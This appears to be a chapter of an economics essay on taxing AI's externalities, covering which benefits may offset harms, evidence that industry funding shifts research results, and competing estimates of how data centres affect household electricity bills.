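In *An evaluation of the FDA's analysis of the costs and benefits* (Acemoglu, Gruber and colleagues, 2014), nine economists replied that the agency had understated the benefits of the labels and overstated the costs. *Top Economists Tell FDA Its Cost-Benefit Analyses of Tobacco Rules are Badly Flawed* (Myers, 2014) summarises their reasons. Most smokers become addicted as children, most regret it, and many smoke mainly to avoid withdrawal, so the economists wanted the agency to leave out nearly all of the "lost pleasure". The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, paid for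 their work.

Levy and colleagues think the agency was wrong to start by estimating the health gain and then subtracting from it, because what an informed smoker will pay for a pack already reflects the damage to the smoker's health.

Suppose a smoker pays $5 for a pack, gets $9 of enjoyment from it and expects it to do $3 of damage to their health. If the damage is $3, the smoker gains $1 from the pack, so a label that deters them from buying it makes them $1 worse off. If the damage is really $6, the label makes them $2 better off, because they avoid $6 of damage and give up $4 of enjoyment beyond the price. To match these results, the FDA's method would have to deduct 133% of the health benefit in the first case and 67% in the second. Choosing the right percentage requires knowing how badly smokers misjudge the risk, which is what the two groups of economists disagreed about.

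An externality tax excludes both smokers' pleasure and the damage to their own health. Subtracting the pleasure from the harm to bystanders repeats the error of the $30 average gain. If buyers misjudge what a product does to them, the authority may have a reason to charge for that too, but as a separate amount. Likewise, if somebody spends every evening with a companion chatbot, neither their enjoyment nor their regret changes the right tax on the data centre's soot.

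The FDA has since counted part of what smokers lose more directly. Its *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes*, which analyses a proposed limit on nicotine, lists withdrawal symptoms and cravings as a separate cost to consumers.

### Crop gains from carbon dioxide

Plants need carbon dioxide to grow, so more of it in the air can raise the yields of crops such as wheat and rice. Farmers and the people they feed are outsiders to the sale of electricity to a data centre, and each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the effect. Crop gains therefore pass both parts of the test, and economists who estimate the social cost of carbon include them.

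The dispute is about the size of the benefits. FUND, one of three models behind the US government's earlier value of about $50 a tonne of carbon dioxide, counted an extra tonne as a net benefit to farming. In 2017 Frances Moore and colleagues replaced that part of the model with newer evidence on how heat affects yields. The effect on farming changed from a gain of $2.70 a tonne to a loss of $8.50, and the model's total estimate more than doubled. The economist Ross McKitrick has since argued that a fuller set of crop data doesn't support the increase.

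For electricity from a gas plant, the $11.20 difference comes to about 0.45 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is small compared with the 7.6 cents of carbon damage at $190 a tonne. An authority should also check which benefits its carbon value already includes. Two of the three sets of damage estimates behind the $190 figure account for faster plant growth, so subtracting crop gains from it would count much of that benefit twice.

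### The case for subsidising AI

If the outside benefits of AI were larger than its harms, the best tax would be negative, which is a subsidy. In the invented market, an outside benefit of $28 a unit and a harm of $20 would justify a subsidy of $8 a unit. Brian Albrecht suggests in Economic Forces that the outside benefits of computing may exceed its harms, for two reasons.

The first is learning by doing: producers get better at making something as they make more of it. Suppose the cost of an AI chip falls by 20% each time the industry's total past output doubles. The industry has made 10 million chips at $10,000 each and will make 10 million more. Making an extra 100,000 now would cut the cost of each later chip by about $32, for a total of $320 million. That is $3,200 for each extra chip, about a third of its cost, and the company that makes the chip may receive little of that money.

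The second reason is that AI may be a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg used the term in 1995 for technologies that spread across many industries, keep improving and lead to further inventions. The maker of such a technology can't charge for all the inventions it makes possible, and its users don't get paid for the improvements their demand encourages, so both innovate too little.

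The case for subtracting benefits is strongest for the pollution charge, because the pollution damage is small compared with what AI might add to the economy. Muller compares the $3.7 billion of damage attributed to AI's electricity with several assumed boosts to American GDP. If AI adds 0.5%, outsiders would need to receive 2.4% of the gain for their benefit to match the damage. If AI adds 0.1%, they would need to receive 12%.

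Muller assumes these boosts rather than measuring them, and the damage would more than double if AI used 2% of the country's electricity. The basic argument still holds, because a modest spillover would be enough, but it needs evidence that the benefits reach outsiders and that they rise with the electricity or compute being taxed.

### Which of AI's benefits pass the test

**Productivity.** Most productivity gains from AI go to the firms that buy it. ITIF objects that a tax would slow these gains when official forecasts put American labour productivity growth at only 1.4% a year, compared with more than 3% in many years of the 1960s. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* similarly argues that AI's contribution to GDP can offset disruptions such as job loss.

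Suppose an accounting firm pays $1,000 for AI that saves it $1,500 of work, and the AI does $20 of harm to outsiders. The firm would still buy the AI if it were taxed $20. The tax stops only purchases that would gain the buyer less than the $20 of harm, and society is better off without those. If competition makes the firm pass the $500 saving on to its clients, they gain what the firm gives up, which is a pecuniary effect. Taxpayers gain when the extra income is taxed, but the call-centre estimate of the cost of a layoff already subtracts that revenue.

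The case for subtracting benefits is stronger for some of the uses that ITIF lists than for others. A public weather service gives its forecasts away, so its computing budget may not reflect what they are worth to farmers and sailors. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud mainly protects itself, and may drive the fraudsters to another bank.

Muller also compares the damage from all data centres with the output of the data-processing industry, which was $544 billion in 2024. Nationally the damage is about 5% of output, but the share varies greatly by state.

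| State | Damage as a share of industry output | Damage per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | 551% | 10 cents |
| Wyoming | 215% | 11 cents |
| Iowa | 76% | 15 cents |
| Virginia | 31% | 9 cents |
| United States | 5% | 10 cents |

The comparison with GDP helps to answer whether a country should have data centres at all, but not what the last kilowatt-hour should cost. Critics therefore can't use North Dakota's share to justify a heavy tax, nor can the industry use the national figure to justify none. North Dakota's share is seven times Iowa's, but its damage per kilowatt-hour is a third lower, so its tax should be lower too. GDP mostly measures what customers paid. Muller describes the comparison as illustrative and points out that GDP leaves out spillovers, which are the benefits that might justify a deduction.

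Learning by doing makes chips cheaper, but this benefit may be subtracted from the harm only if the lessons reach other companies. Albrecht suspects that nearly all of the improvement in AI chips may be internal to Nvidia. If so, the company already takes most of the $3,200 into account when it decides how many chips to make. Any remaining benefit comes from making chips, so it may justify a lower tax on chips but not on the electricity they use for years afterwards.

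Knowledge can be a real benefit to outsiders, as when a company publishes a training method that saves its rivals $30 million. But the size of the benefit depends on what the company publishes, not on how much compute it buys. A data centre used only to answer customers' questions may produce no knowledge that others can use. Published methods can also make dangerous models cheaper to train, so an authority that subtracts the benefit from the harm should also charge for the added risk.

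The case for subtracting benefits from the harm is stronger for medical progress than for productivity in general. Suppose a drug company expects to earn $105 million from the patent on a new drug that it can find with $100 million of computing. The drug would be worth another $1 billion to patients, who aren't party to the computing purchase. A 20% tax on compute would raise the cost to $120 million and stop the project, and society would lose far more than the harm the tax was meant to prevent. But only computing that leads to new drugs produces this external benefit, and a discount on all compute would give the same help to a company writing spam.

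**Reducing other risks.** An AI model might help researchers stop a pandemic or fix software flaws that criminals exploit. These benefits go to outsiders, and an authority can value them in the same way as the harm. The training run that adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing every American would be charged $3.4 billion. If it also lowers the chance of an equally deadly pandemic by 0.4 in a million, the charge should fall to about $2 billion.

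The authority should then ask what would have happened without the run. If another company would have trained an equally helpful model a month later, the run deserves credit only for that month's benefits. If five companies are racing and the authority holds each responsible for a disaster the others would have caused anyway, it can't deny each of them credit for contributing to a vaccine because the others would have contributed anyway. It should estimate the good and the harm from the whole group of runs that the tax could prevent.

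### When a separate subsidy works better

Even a benefit that passes the test may not justify cutting the tax. Suppose two equally large users of computing each do $20 of harm per unit. A laboratory that publishes its results brings outsiders $16 of benefit per unit, and a marketing firm brings them none. The average benefit is $8, so the authority might cut the tax to $12 for both. But the laboratory should pay a net $4 and the marketing firm $20, so the laboratory would use too little computing and the marketing firm too much. If each cuts its use by one unit for every dollar of tax, society loses $64. A $20 tax on both, with a $16 payment per unit to the laboratory, avoids this loss, and the tax revenue helps fund the payment.

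Cutting the tax also weakens the incentive to reduce pollution. Under a charge on nitrogen oxides, the operator of an on-site gas turbine would save about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour by fitting a filter. If the filter costs 0.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the operator fits it. If lawmakers halve the charge because AI is good for science, the saving drops to half a cent and the operator leaves the filter off, even though fitting it would not have made the science any worse.

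Governments already use research grants, tax credits and patents to reward companies for some of the benefits they create for others, and a lower externality tax shouldn't reward the same benefits again. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres is worth nearly $2 billion a year, more than three times what the state's electricity tax is meant to raise. If lawmakers defend the exemption by pointing to spillovers, they have already rewarded companies for those benefits.

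A separate subsidy isn't always practical. The same tonne of carbon dioxide causes both crop gains and harm, so the only sensible course is to subtract the gains from the harm. In other cases, officials can't tell who creates the benefit, or companies can relabel ordinary work as research to collect the subsidy. Albrecht doubts that anyone knows enough to design a good subsidy for compute. A state may also be unwilling to pay for discoveries that mostly help people elsewhere, and a legislature that passes a tax may never pass the subsidy.

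The authority can then lower the tax, but by less than the average benefit if the users who create it are the least likely to cut back. Suppose that, for each dollar of tax, the laboratory gives up one unit and the marketing firm three. By the weighted-average rule for a single rate, the right deduction is:

(1 × $16 + 3 × $0) ÷ 4 = $4

The best single tax is therefore $16, whereas using the average benefit would give $12. If the laboratory were three times as responsive as the other user, the deduction would be $12 and the tax $8. A company asking for a deduction has a reason to claim that a tax would stop its most useful work first, so the authority needs evidence of how the company would respond to the tax as well as evidence of the benefit.

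## How funding shifts research results

A company facing an externality tax can pay for research on the harm, and industry-funded researchers reach results that suit the industry more often than other researchers do. In *Meat industry*, a post on the blog Food Politics, the nutritionist Marion Nestle credits Sheldon Krimsky with naming this the "funding effect". The best evidence comes from medicine, where thousands of studies address similar questions and usually name their sponsors.

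### Drugs and medical devices

Insurers and governments often decide whether to pay for a treatment by its cost per quality-adjusted life year, a year of life in full health. If a new drug costs $30,000 more than the old one and gives patients an extra half-year of full health, it costs $60,000 per quality-adjusted life year. Insurers and governments compare this figure with a threshold, commonly $50,000, $100,000 or $150,000. The manufacturer gains from a low figure, much as a taxed company gains from a low damage estimate.

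Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, compared 8,192 cost effectiveness analyses from 1976 to 2021. Industry fully or partly funded 29.7% of them. A cost below $50,000 was reported in 78.1% of the industry-funded studies, compared with 65.4% of the others.

Researchers usually report such gaps as odds ratios. The odds of a result are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, so they are about 3.6 for the sponsored studies (78.1 ÷ 21.9) and about 1.9 for the others (65.4 ÷ 34.6). Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.9. After adjusting for disease, country, study type and other factors, Xie and Zhou estimated it at 2.06. The odds ratio was 2.95 at the $100,000 threshold and 3.34 at $150,000.

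About 93% of sponsored studies fell below the threshold, against 81% of the others, so sponsored studies were only 1.15 times as likely to do so. The odds ratio is much higher, at 3.34, because odds ratios get large when nearly every study in one group reaches the same result. The gap is easier to see in the unfavorable results. Only 7% of sponsored studies gave the treatment a bad result at $150,000, against 19% of the others.

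For setting a tax, the size of an estimate matters more than whether it falls above or below a threshold. Among studies of treatments that worked better and cost more, the cost per healthy year was 33% lower in the sponsored ones. If an independent study estimated a drug's cost at $60,000 per healthy year, a typical sponsored study would estimate about $40,000. Nobody knows whether estimates of AI's harms would shrink by the same proportion. If they did, the tax in the invented market would be set at $13.33 instead of the correct $20, and society would lose about 11% of the gain from taxing correctly.

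The gap also depended on the method. Sponsored studies reported much lower costs than unsponsored ones when researchers used a model, which combines numbers from many sources and projects them years ahead. Xie and Zhou found no significant difference when researchers took costs and benefits directly from the patients in one clinical trial. They point to earlier evidence that sponsored modellers choose inputs that favour the product. This is a problem for an externality tax, because estimates of deaths from soot, the social cost of carbon and the chance of a catastrophe all come from models.

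The standard reference for clinical trials is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 in every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would.

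The usual flaws of badly run trials did not explain the difference. Sponsored trials assigned patients at random and kept track of them about as well as other trials did, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting the drug. An official who graded studies with a standard checklist would probably miss the bias.

### Meat and second-hand smoke

The gaps are much larger in nutrition research. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, classified the conclusions of 500 studies of meat and health.

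| Ties to the meat industry | Favourable to meat | Neutral or unfavourable | Share favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 54 | 24 | 69% |
| Unclear | 23 | 76 | 23% |
| None | 28 | 295 | 9% |

The odds of a favourable conclusion were 54 ÷ 24 = 2.25 with declared ties and 28 ÷ 295 = 0.095 without, an odds ratio of about 24. Adjusting for study type and quality reduced it to 16.4. Teimouri and colleagues describe this as "16 times more likely", but it is a ratio of odds. The shares of favourable conclusions in the table differ by a factor of eight, which is still large. All 16 studies with an author from the industry favoured meat.

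Studies with unclear ties favoured meat more often than those without ties. Some of them probably had undeclared industry funding. Only about half of the 63 studies that acknowledged meat-industry funding listed it as a conflict of interest.

The meat review measured only conclusions, and most were classified by only one reader each, though the readers did not yet know who had funded the studies. The gap in nutrition research as a whole may be far smaller. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis in which industry-funded studies reported only 3.2% more positive findings than others. That analysis counted findings across many foods, while the meat review assessed the conclusions that papers on one contested product drew from their findings.

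Second-hand smoke shows how much funding bias can matter for a tax. Viscusi's estimate of what smoking costs other people depended heavily on how many bystanders it kills. In a talk summarised in the National Academies' *Do Sponsoring Organizations Influence Research?* (2023), the research-integrity specialist Lisa Bero described a comparison of review articles on the harms of second-hand smoke. Reviews with tobacco-industry sponsorship were almost 90 times more likely to conclude that it was harmless, a figure best read as an odds ratio. The comparison accounted for each review's topic, year and whether it was peer-reviewed, and only the sponsor was associated with the conclusion.

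### Economists with a stake in the answer

Economic estimates are closer to what a tax authority would use. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) traces the work of Charles River Associates, a consulting firm that the oil industry hired from the 1990s onwards to estimate the cost of climate policies. In 1991 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, paid for a report by the economist David Montgomery. He concluded that cutting carbon emissions by 20% would need a tax of $200 a ton and reduce national output by 1.7% by 2020. In 1998 he and a colleague, again with the institute's money, put the cost of the Kyoto climate treaty at $100 billion a year, ten times the Clinton administration's figure.

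Much of the estimated cost came from the firm's assumptions. Its 1997 model assumed that clean energy would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times as much if it turned out cheaper than expected. Countries in the model therefore cut emissions mainly by using less energy. The model also put no money value on slower warming or cleaner air. Paul Bernstein, one of the economists, still thinks the cost analysis was sound, but he regrets that he could not tell "the whole story".

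People who cited the results tended to leave out the sponsor. The 1991 report acknowledged the institute's funding, but when one of the institute's executives cited it in a letter to the *New York Times*, he called the firm "an economics research organization" and did not mention who had paid for the work. Senators later quoted the report's figures while opposing a series of climate bills. Franta thinks the estimates played a key role in defeating those bills, but that is harder to establish because many of the senators would probably have voted no anyway.

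An externality tax depends on the harm, so a cost estimate like this cannot set its rate. Montgomery also estimated the harm, which he put at negligible before 2100 and at most 0.5% of output after that. This estimate would have mattered most for the tax rate, but Franta says Montgomery had little evidence for it.

Tobacco companies have similarly argued that a higher tax prevents less harm if it mostly sends smokers to the black market, just as a tax on data centres prevents less if they move abroad. Companies have paid for surveys that estimate the share of smuggled cigarettes, often by collecting empty packs from the street. If 200 of 1,000 packs are foreign and travellers bought 80 of those legally, the smuggled share is 12%, but counting every foreign pack as smuggled gives 20%. In a 2019 review in the journal *Tobacco Control*, Allen Gallagher and colleagues found that most assessments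 of the industry's data judged its smuggling estimates to be higher than independent ones. Even an accurate estimate of today's share would not show how many more smokers would switch to smuggled cigarettes if the tax rose.

Public bodies have a stake in some estimates too. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought large quantities of bonds to hold down long-term interest rates, a policy known as quantitative easing. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of whether it worked. Every study by central-bank researchers found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of those by academics. On average, bond purchases worth 1% of national output raised output by 0.24% at the peak. Estimates in papers written entirely by central bankers were about 0.15 percentage points higher than those in papers by academics, a gap of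 nearly two thirds of that average.

Central bankers who reported larger effects on output went on to better jobs. In a survey of 24 central banks, 38% said management always reviewed research papers before release.

Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, reanalysed the data with methods that give less weight to extreme estimates. The gap in the peak effect on output shrank from 0.16 points in the simplest comparison to 0.06 or 0.02, depending on the method, and neither smaller gap was statistically significant. The findings about careers and wording held up. Weale and Wieladek have a stake in the dispute, since they wrote some of the papers in the sample while working at the Bank of England, but their calculation is easy to check because the original data are public.

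In their reply, *Fifty shades of QE robust evidence*, Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues argue that the extreme estimates deserve full weight because leading central bankers and newspapers have relied on them. They also found that the gap was positive throughout the range of estimates, though mostly not significant. Both sides may be right, since a typical central-bank study may differ little from a typical academic one, while the very high estimates come mostly from central banks. Those high estimates would still matter for a tax, because an authority that averages all the published estimates gives a few extreme ones a lot of influence.

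### How an estimate can tilt without fraud

Few of these cases involved made-up data. Researchers make many choices in a study, and a sponsor can benefit if several of those choices push the result in the same direction.

Funders first influence results by choosing which questions to study. Bero reports that Coca-Cola was much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar. Tobacco companies ran a Center for Indoor Air Research, whose peer-reviewed projects covered topics such as carpet fumes and whether office plants clean the air, but never second-hand smoke. The carpet studies may all have been correct, but if nobody studies a harm, the authority setting the tax has no estimate of it and may not tax it.

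The next choices affect the estimate itself. Suppose one unit of an activity does $20 of harm to outsiders. Of this, $5 is early deaths this year, $3 is illness this year, and $12 is the present value of damage 50 years from now, at a 2% annual discount rate. The table shows how the estimate changes as a researcher adds three choices one at a time.

| Choice | Estimated harm per unit |
|---|---|
| Count everything | $20.00 |
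| Leave out illness that doesn't kill | $17.00 |
| Discount the future at 3% a year, not 2% | $12.40 |
| Assume that without this activity, a quarter of it would move to something equally harmful | $9.30 |

An honest researcher could defend each of the three choices. Muller also left out illness, economists have argued over discount rates for decades, and some activity does move elsewhere. Together, the choices cut the tax by more than half. In the hypothetical market, a tax of $9.30 would lose about 29% of the possible gain.

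The last row, the choice of comparison case, can strongly affect a study's results. A drug looks better next to a weak rival than next to a strong one, and a gas turbine looks clean next to a coal plant. Xie and Zhou could not check whether sponsored studies had chosen suitable comparisons, because their database didn't record enough detail.

Funding can also affect which results get published. Of 19 industry-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain, seven were never published, according to the National Academies. In some of the published trials, the company had replaced the outcome it planned to measure with one that gave a statistically significant result. Similarly, a modeller can run a damage model with 20 sets of assumptions and publish only the three results that show the least harm. Readers would have no way to know about the other 17.

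A study's conclusion can then be worded more favourably than its numbers justify. Epstein (2007), in *Influence of pharmaceutical funding on the conclusions of meta-analyses*, reports that in one comparison of meta-analyses of blood-pressure drugs, 55% of those funded by a single drug company had favourable results, but 92% had favourable conclusions. Central bankers also described their findings more favourably than academics did, seemingly even when the effects they reported were just as large. Wording shouldn't change a tax rate, which depends on the numbers, but a lawmaker who reads only the summary of a damage study may misjudge the harm.

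### Paying for doubt

A company may not need to convince people that its product is safe if it can persuade them that nobody knows. In the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), the epidemiologist David Michaels quotes a tobacco-industry memo that reads "Doubt is our product". He also describes consulting firms that specialise in creating doubt. In 2002 West Virginia followed the recommendation of one of these firms and set the safe level of a DuPont chemical in drinking water at 150 parts per billion. The US Environmental Protection Agency later advised a limit of 70 parts per trillion, more than 2,000 times lower, and has since reduced it much further.

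*Manufacturing Doubt* (2018), by the economists Yann Bramoullé and Caroline Orset, models how much a polluting industry would spend to make citizens doubt that its pollution does harm. In the model, scientists are unsure whether it does. The government means well but sets the emissions tax according to what citizens believe. Citizens can't tell the industry's studies from independent ones, so they give both the same weight.

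Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that a company would owe a $100 million tax if everyone were certain of the harm, and that the tax is proportional to the probability the public gives that harm. Each study the company funds costs $10 million and halves the odds the public gives the harm. If scientists put the probability at 50%, the odds start at 1 to 1. Two studies lower the public's odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The company spends $20 million to cut its tax from $50 million to $20 million.

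| Scientists' probability of harm | Studies the company buys | Public's probability of harm | Tax bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10% | $10 million |
| 50% | 2 | 20% | $20 million |
| 80% | 4 | 20% | $20 million |
| 98% | 8 | 16% | $16 million |
| 99% | 0 | 99% | $99 million |

Bramoullé and Orset found that a company spends more on studies as scientists become more certain of harm, then stops abruptly. It gives up at 99% certainty because it would need nine studies, costing $90 million, to cut its tax bill to $16 million, and paying the full tax is cheaper. Until then, the tax hardly changes, even though scientists have gone from even odds to near certainty. So a government that sees steady public opinion and a stable, low tax can't conclude that the evidence of harm is weak.

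The result depends on the government following public opinion and the public not checking who funded the studies. If people gave sponsored studies less weight, each study would save the company less tax, and the company would fund fewer of them or none.

Doubt also has less effect on a government that taxes expected harm. Suppose researchers agree that a unit does $20 of harm, and a new study then persuades everyone that the figure is equally likely to be $10 or $30. The average is still $20, so the tax should stay the same. With catastrophic risk, more uncertainty can raise the tax, as it did with the pessimistic rival model. Doubt lowers the tax when officials treat an unproven harm as zero. According to Michaels, the consulting firms exploit this tendency to presume that a chemical, like a defendant, is innocent until proven guilty.

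### Whether the money is the cause

All of this evidence is correlational. Nobody has assigned funding to researchers at random, and sponsored studies may differ from others for reasons other than pressure from sponsors.

Companies may sponsor studies of better products, since a firm has little reason to pay for a cost-effectiveness study of a drug it expects to fail. Researchers can test this explanation by comparing estimates for the same product. In Britain, manufacturers submit estimates to NICE, which advises on which treatments the health service should fund, and university teams then make their own. Miners, Garau and Fidan (2005), in *Comparing estimates of cost effectiveness*, paired the two sets from the first 62 of these appraisals. John-Baptiste and Bell (2010), in *Industry sponsored bias in cost effectiveness analyses*, note that the manufacturers' estimates of cost per healthy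 year were significantly lower than the academics'. Better products can't explain the difference, though the comparison doesn't show which estimates were closer to the truth.

The difference between models and trials also suggests that funding shifts results. If sponsored products really were better value, the advantage should appear in single trials that measure costs and benefits, as well as in models. In Xie and Zhou's data, the odds ratio at the $50,000 threshold was 2.16 for models but 1.12 for trials. The trial estimate is uncertain, but its whole range (0.74 to 1.68) is below the range for models, which starts at 1.90.

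Sponsors may also choose researchers who already agree with them, which is harder to rule out. Fabo and colleagues offer this as the "more benign" explanation of their results. Economists who believe in government action may go to work for central banks, while sceptics may stay in universities. One finding suggests that employers also influence results. The leaders of Germany's central bank openly criticised quantitative easing, and its researchers found smaller effects on output than academics did. But this evidence is statistically weak, and sceptical economists may have chosen to work there.

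The distinction matters less for a tax authority than it would in a misconduct trial. Suppose five economists honestly think that a unit of some activity does $10 of harm, and five others honestly think it does $30. If each publishes one study, the average is $20. If the industry then pays each of the first five to publish three more, there are 25 studies with an average of $14. Nobody has lied or changed their mind, but an authority that uses the average would set the tax 30% lower than it would have without the industry's funding.

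Trials with more industry involvement seem to favour the sponsor more often, which is some evidence that the funding affects the results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials with only industry funding favoured the sponsor's product, against 80% of trials that combined industry money with other sources. Still, public funders may prefer to join trials whose outcome is less certain, which could produce the same pattern.

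A gap between industry-funded and independent studies also doesn't show that the independent ones are unbiased. Academics need publications to keep their jobs, and journals are more willing to publish striking results, so an academic who studies pollution has some reason to find a large harm. If the industry estimate is $10 and the independent estimate is $20, the true harm could be $17. A tax based on the independent estimate would then be $3 too high, and one based on the industry estimate would be $7 too low.

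Advocacy groups and governments also fund research. At the National Academies workshop, the cardiologist Adrian Hernandez named government agencies among the funders that can influence results. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, produced an estimate of unreported fraud that is probably too high. Reviews of industry funding provide little evidence of how common such bias is. Xie and Zhou, for instance, put government-funded, charity-funded and unfunded studies in a single group, so a bias among the charity-funded studies would not show up. Advocacy groups have smaller budgets than industry, so they may shift the average estimate less, but any one of their estimates could be as far off as an industry-funded one. The government that sets an externality tax also collects the revenue, so a finance ministry short of money has an incentive to favor a high damage estimate.

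## Who pays for estimates of AI's harms

Research on AI's harms is too new for anyone to sort thousands of studies by sponsor, as medical researchers have done. The best place to look for a funding effect is the question of whether data centres raise other customers' electricity bills, because technology companies, a market monitor, a government laboratory and a central bank have all worked on it.

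### Data centres and electricity bills

Amazon paid the consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics (E3) to find out whether its data centres pay utilities enough to cover the cost of serving them. *Tailored for Scale* (Riu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined Amazon sites served by four utilities, in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi, and found that Amazon's payments covered the cost in all four places. The surplus averaged $33,500 a year per megawatt, or about $3.4 million for a 100-megawatt site, and utilities could use it to cut other customers' bills. Amazon supplied data and reviewed the analysis before publication, though E3 describes the conclusions as its own.

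Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) is much less favourable to the industry. Monitoring Analytics is the independent monitor of the PJM electricity market. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available at peak demand, and the monitor attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges from the last four auctions to data centres. Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, and the monitor calculates that it would have cost $103.40 without data centres' effect on the auctions. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $11 more a month if its utility passed on the whole difference.

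Both results can be true. Suppose existing customers buy 100 units of power at $10 each. A data centre then buys 10 more, so the grid has to use plants that cost slightly more to run, and the price rises to $11 for everyone. The data centre pays $110 for power that cost about $105 to generate, a surplus of $5. The other customers pay $100 more in total. E3's method would count the $5, and the monitor's would count the $100.

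E3 studied each Amazon site on its own, without modelling changes in supply and demand elsewhere. POWER, a trade magazine, points out that it also left out the regional power lines and new plants that data centres may together require. The monitor's $11 covers only the capacity auctions, not the price of electricity or transmission, as Utility Dive (2026) notes. The monitor also does not credit data centres for sharing a utility's fixed costs.

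Much of the monitor's total also comes from data centres that don't exist yet. Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction was for sites that might open by the delivery year. Customers pay that money even if the sites never open, but in that case the cause will have been a bad forecast.

### How much of the gap is scope

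Kay and colleagues estimate that data centres had already raised American wholesale electricity prices by 2% to 6%. If wholesale power makes up half of a $134 monthly bill, that adds about $1 to $4 a month. Their model leaves out grid costs, which might rise or fall per customer.

CloudHQ, a data-centre developer, hired E3 to study Dominion, Virginia's largest utility. E3 (2026) modelled Dominion's system with and without about 1.6 gigawatts of data-centre demand that forecasters had not expected in 2018. It estimated that this demand saved a typical household $2 a month, because data centres covered more of the utility's costs than they added. The estimate is based on Dominion's 2023 rate review, so it doesn't reflect the expensive auctions that followed.

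A Georgia Tech working paper by Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng found larger effects. They compared counties before and after a first data centre opened. In counties that shared a utility with few neighbouring counties, household electricity prices rose by 3.6%, or about $5 on the same bill. The typical first data centre was small, at 10 megawatts, and companies may build in counties that were already growing.

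The highest figure comes from JLARC, the research arm of Virginia's legislature. Its *Data Centers in Virginia* includes an independent forecast that, without constraints, the state's power demand would double within ten years, mainly because of data centres. Demand could triple by 2040, and JLARC said this could add $37 a month to Dominion customers' bills, according to Henrico Citizen's *Legislative report*.

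| Source | Place and period | What the estimate covers | Monthly effect on a household |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3, for CloudHQ | Dominion's area, 2023 rates | Dominion's costs and who pays them | −$2 |
| Kay and colleagues | United States, 2021–25 | Cost of generating power | +$1 to $4 |
| Yue and Zeng | Some US counties, 2010–24 | Retail prices after a first data centre | +$5 |
| Monitoring Analytics | PJM, first half of 2026 | Capacity auctions | +$11 |
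| JLARC | Dominion's area, 2040 | Meeting up to three times the demand | +$37 |

The estimate the industry paid for is the only one in the table that shows a saving. But it differs from the three other estimates of past effects by only $3 to $13, and some of that gap comes from comparing one utility at 2023 rates with other places and years. The $37 estimate is much further from all four because it projects ahead to 2040.

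E3's work for different clients gives a better clue to what sponsors influence. The firm also modelled costs for JLARC and found, as it had for Amazon, that data centres had been paying their share. But JLARC also wanted to know about the future of the whole system, and E3 concluded that rapid growth was unlikely to push rates down soon unless utilities first invested heavily in plants and power lines. Mark Gribbin, JLARC's chief legislative analyst, explained in Cardinal News' *Data centers driving immense increase in Virginia energy demand, report says* (2024) that when a utility builds a gas plant, all its customers pay part of the cost. For Amazon, E3 projected a surplus of up to $6.1 million per site in 2030, again treating each site in isolation. Most of the difference between the two forecasts therefore comes from their scope, which the sponsor probably influenced.

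The same firm's review for the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, supports this reading. In *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026) calculated that growth in demand, mainly from data centres, caused about half of the increase in PJM's capacity price between two auctions. The monitor's estimate is higher, because its 46% is a share of all charges rather than of the increase. Still, the industry's consultants and the monitor reached fairly similar estimates when they looked at the same market.

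Data Center Coalition (2026) announced that the review found "no historical evidence that data centers are driving increases in residential electricity costs". Beer and colleagues found no evidence that other customers had *subsidised* data centres, which is a different claim. In the example above, nobody subsidises the data centre, yet everyone else pays $100 more. The review also treats its sources unevenly. It spends a long paragraph on the weaknesses of the Georgia Tech paper but mentions in a footnote that E3 projected Amazon's future surplus in isolation. PG&E's *How data centers like Amazon's can lower electricity bills* goes further and presents the Amazon study as proof that data centres don't raise bills. PG&E is one of the four utilities in the study and sells the power.

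Researchers with different funders agree on more than the headlines suggest. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the US government funds, found that average retail electricity prices mostly fell between 2019 and 2025 in states where demand grew, except in PJM. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) reports the same national pattern and the same exception. So does DeCourcey and Saraswat's *US retail electricity rate trends analysis*, which the consulting firm Charles River Associates prepared for the utilities' trade association. Franta traced the same firm's climate-policy estimates to oil money. The national pattern is only a correlation. It could partly reflect data centres choosing states with cheap power, and in California, wildfire costs raised prices sharply while demand fell.

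These estimates matter less for an externality tax than the amount of argument about them suggests. Most of the monitor's $11 goes to the owners of power plants, so it is largely a pecuniary effect. Amazon's surplus might justify a small deduction, because a buyer who already pays more than the cost of its power needs a slightly lower tax. But E3's estimate of $33,500 per megawatt is only about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour for a site running round the clock, compared with Muller's 10 cents of pollution damage. Even if E3 is exactly right, the deduction would cut the tax by about 4%.

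### Energy and water per prompt

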